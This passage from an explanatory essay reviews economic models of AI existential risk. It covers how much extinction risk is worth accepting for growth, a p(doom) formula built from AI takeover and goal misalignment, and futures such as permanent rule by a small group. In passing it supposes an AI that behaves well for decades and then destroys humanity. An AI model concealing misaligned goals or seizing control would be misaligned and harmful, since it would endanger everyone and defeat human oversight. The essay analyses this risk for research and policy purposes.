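With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption is worth only a 7.1% risk because wellbeing has a ceiling, and ordinary growth would eventually take people most of the way there. If being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, the ceiling is 7. With Jones's discounting, the future is worth 325 on this scale without AI and 350 with infinite consumption. The gamble is worthwhile only if $(1-\delta)\times 350$ is greater than 325, so the risk, $\delta$, must be below 7.1%.

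Longer lives make much more difference, because a lower risk of dying from disease offsets a higher risk of dying from AI. With a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption and no change in lifespans, giving more weight to future people reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. This result depends on people having only one chance to adopt AI. If they could wait a few decades and get the same longer lives with less danger, accepting a 91% risk of extinction would be much worse than waiting.

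Growiec and Prettner add more ways for things to go wrong. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, follow four questions in order. Does AI that can do all valuable work arrive ($p_1$)? Does it take over ($p_2$)? Are its goals misaligned from the start ($p_3$)? If they are not, does it fail to correct its goals when circumstances change ($p_4$)? The probability of doom is

$$P(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

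With invented values of 80%, 50%, 30% and 20%, initial misalignment contributes 12% and later failure 5.6%, for a total of 17.6%. Later failure matters because an AI that behaves well for the first fifty years could still destroy humanity afterwards.

They then calculate how much risk of immediate extinction people should accept in exchange for growth of 30% a year. The limit is about 45% with a risk aversion of 1, but only about 1 in 100,000 with a risk aversion of 2. Jones's limit for a risk aversion of 2 was 4.9%, even with much slower growth.

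Most of this difference seems to come from how rich people already are in each model. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and with a risk aversion of 2, their formula for wellbeing is $1 - 1/C$, which can't exceed 1. Their published results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. At that level, people already have 99.998% of the maximum wellbeing, so even unlimited wealth is worth almost no risk. If people start at 10 times subsistence, the same equations give an acceptable risk of about 5%, close to Jones's figure. The 1 in 100,000 figure therefore shouldn't carry much weight unless one believes that the average consumer today has almost nothing left to gain.

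Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with a risk aversion of 1, it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even with this sacrifice, people would be back at their original level of consumption after about seven years and would keep getting richer, because the economy grows by 30% a year. The broader conclusion, that the world spends far too little on AI safety, does not depend on the exact percentage.

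### What the economic models leave out

Jones acknowledges that people in his models can't spend money to make AI safer or wait until it becomes safer. He also acknowledges that the models treat a certainty that 10% of people will die as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone will, because each person's risk is the same. Anyone who cares about future generations will think the chance of extinction is much worse. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. The original results contained a programming error, and after correcting it in 2025, Houlden found that some pause is optimal in certain cases.

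Growiec and Prettner leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk from AI should be higher than the risk they model. They also point out that the people who decide whether to take the gamble may be a few heads of AI companies, who are probably less risk-averse than most people and may feel forced by competitors to go ahead.

Both models also use average consumption, which leaves out how consumption is distributed. Jones observes that poor people have more reason than rich people to risk extinction for growth, since additional consumption is worth more to them. But this holds only if they get a share of the growth. If a few owners of AI received all of it, everyone else would run the same risk of extinction without any increase in their own consumption.

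The most serious omission is the range of futures between abundance and extinction. *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024) describes such AI as a threshold beyond which civilisation will either greatly accelerate its growth or vanish. This resembles Dichotomy and leaves out both permanent dictatorship and catastrophes from which survivors rebuild. In Jones's model, the comfortable future would count as a complete success because everyone is alive and consumes a great deal. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of doom but give it the same value as extinction.

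Adding just one such future can reverse the answer. In Jones's calculation for a risk aversion of 2, infinite consumption raises the value of the future from 325 to 350. Suppose that AI also brings a 20% chance of permanent rule by a small group, under which life is worth only half as much despite all the wealth. The expected value with AI is then

$$0.8 \times 350 + 0.2 \times 175 = 315$$

which is less than the 325 that people could expect without it. The highest acceptable risk of extinction was 7.1% before, and now even a perfectly safe AI, with no chance of killing anyone, would not be worth adopting.
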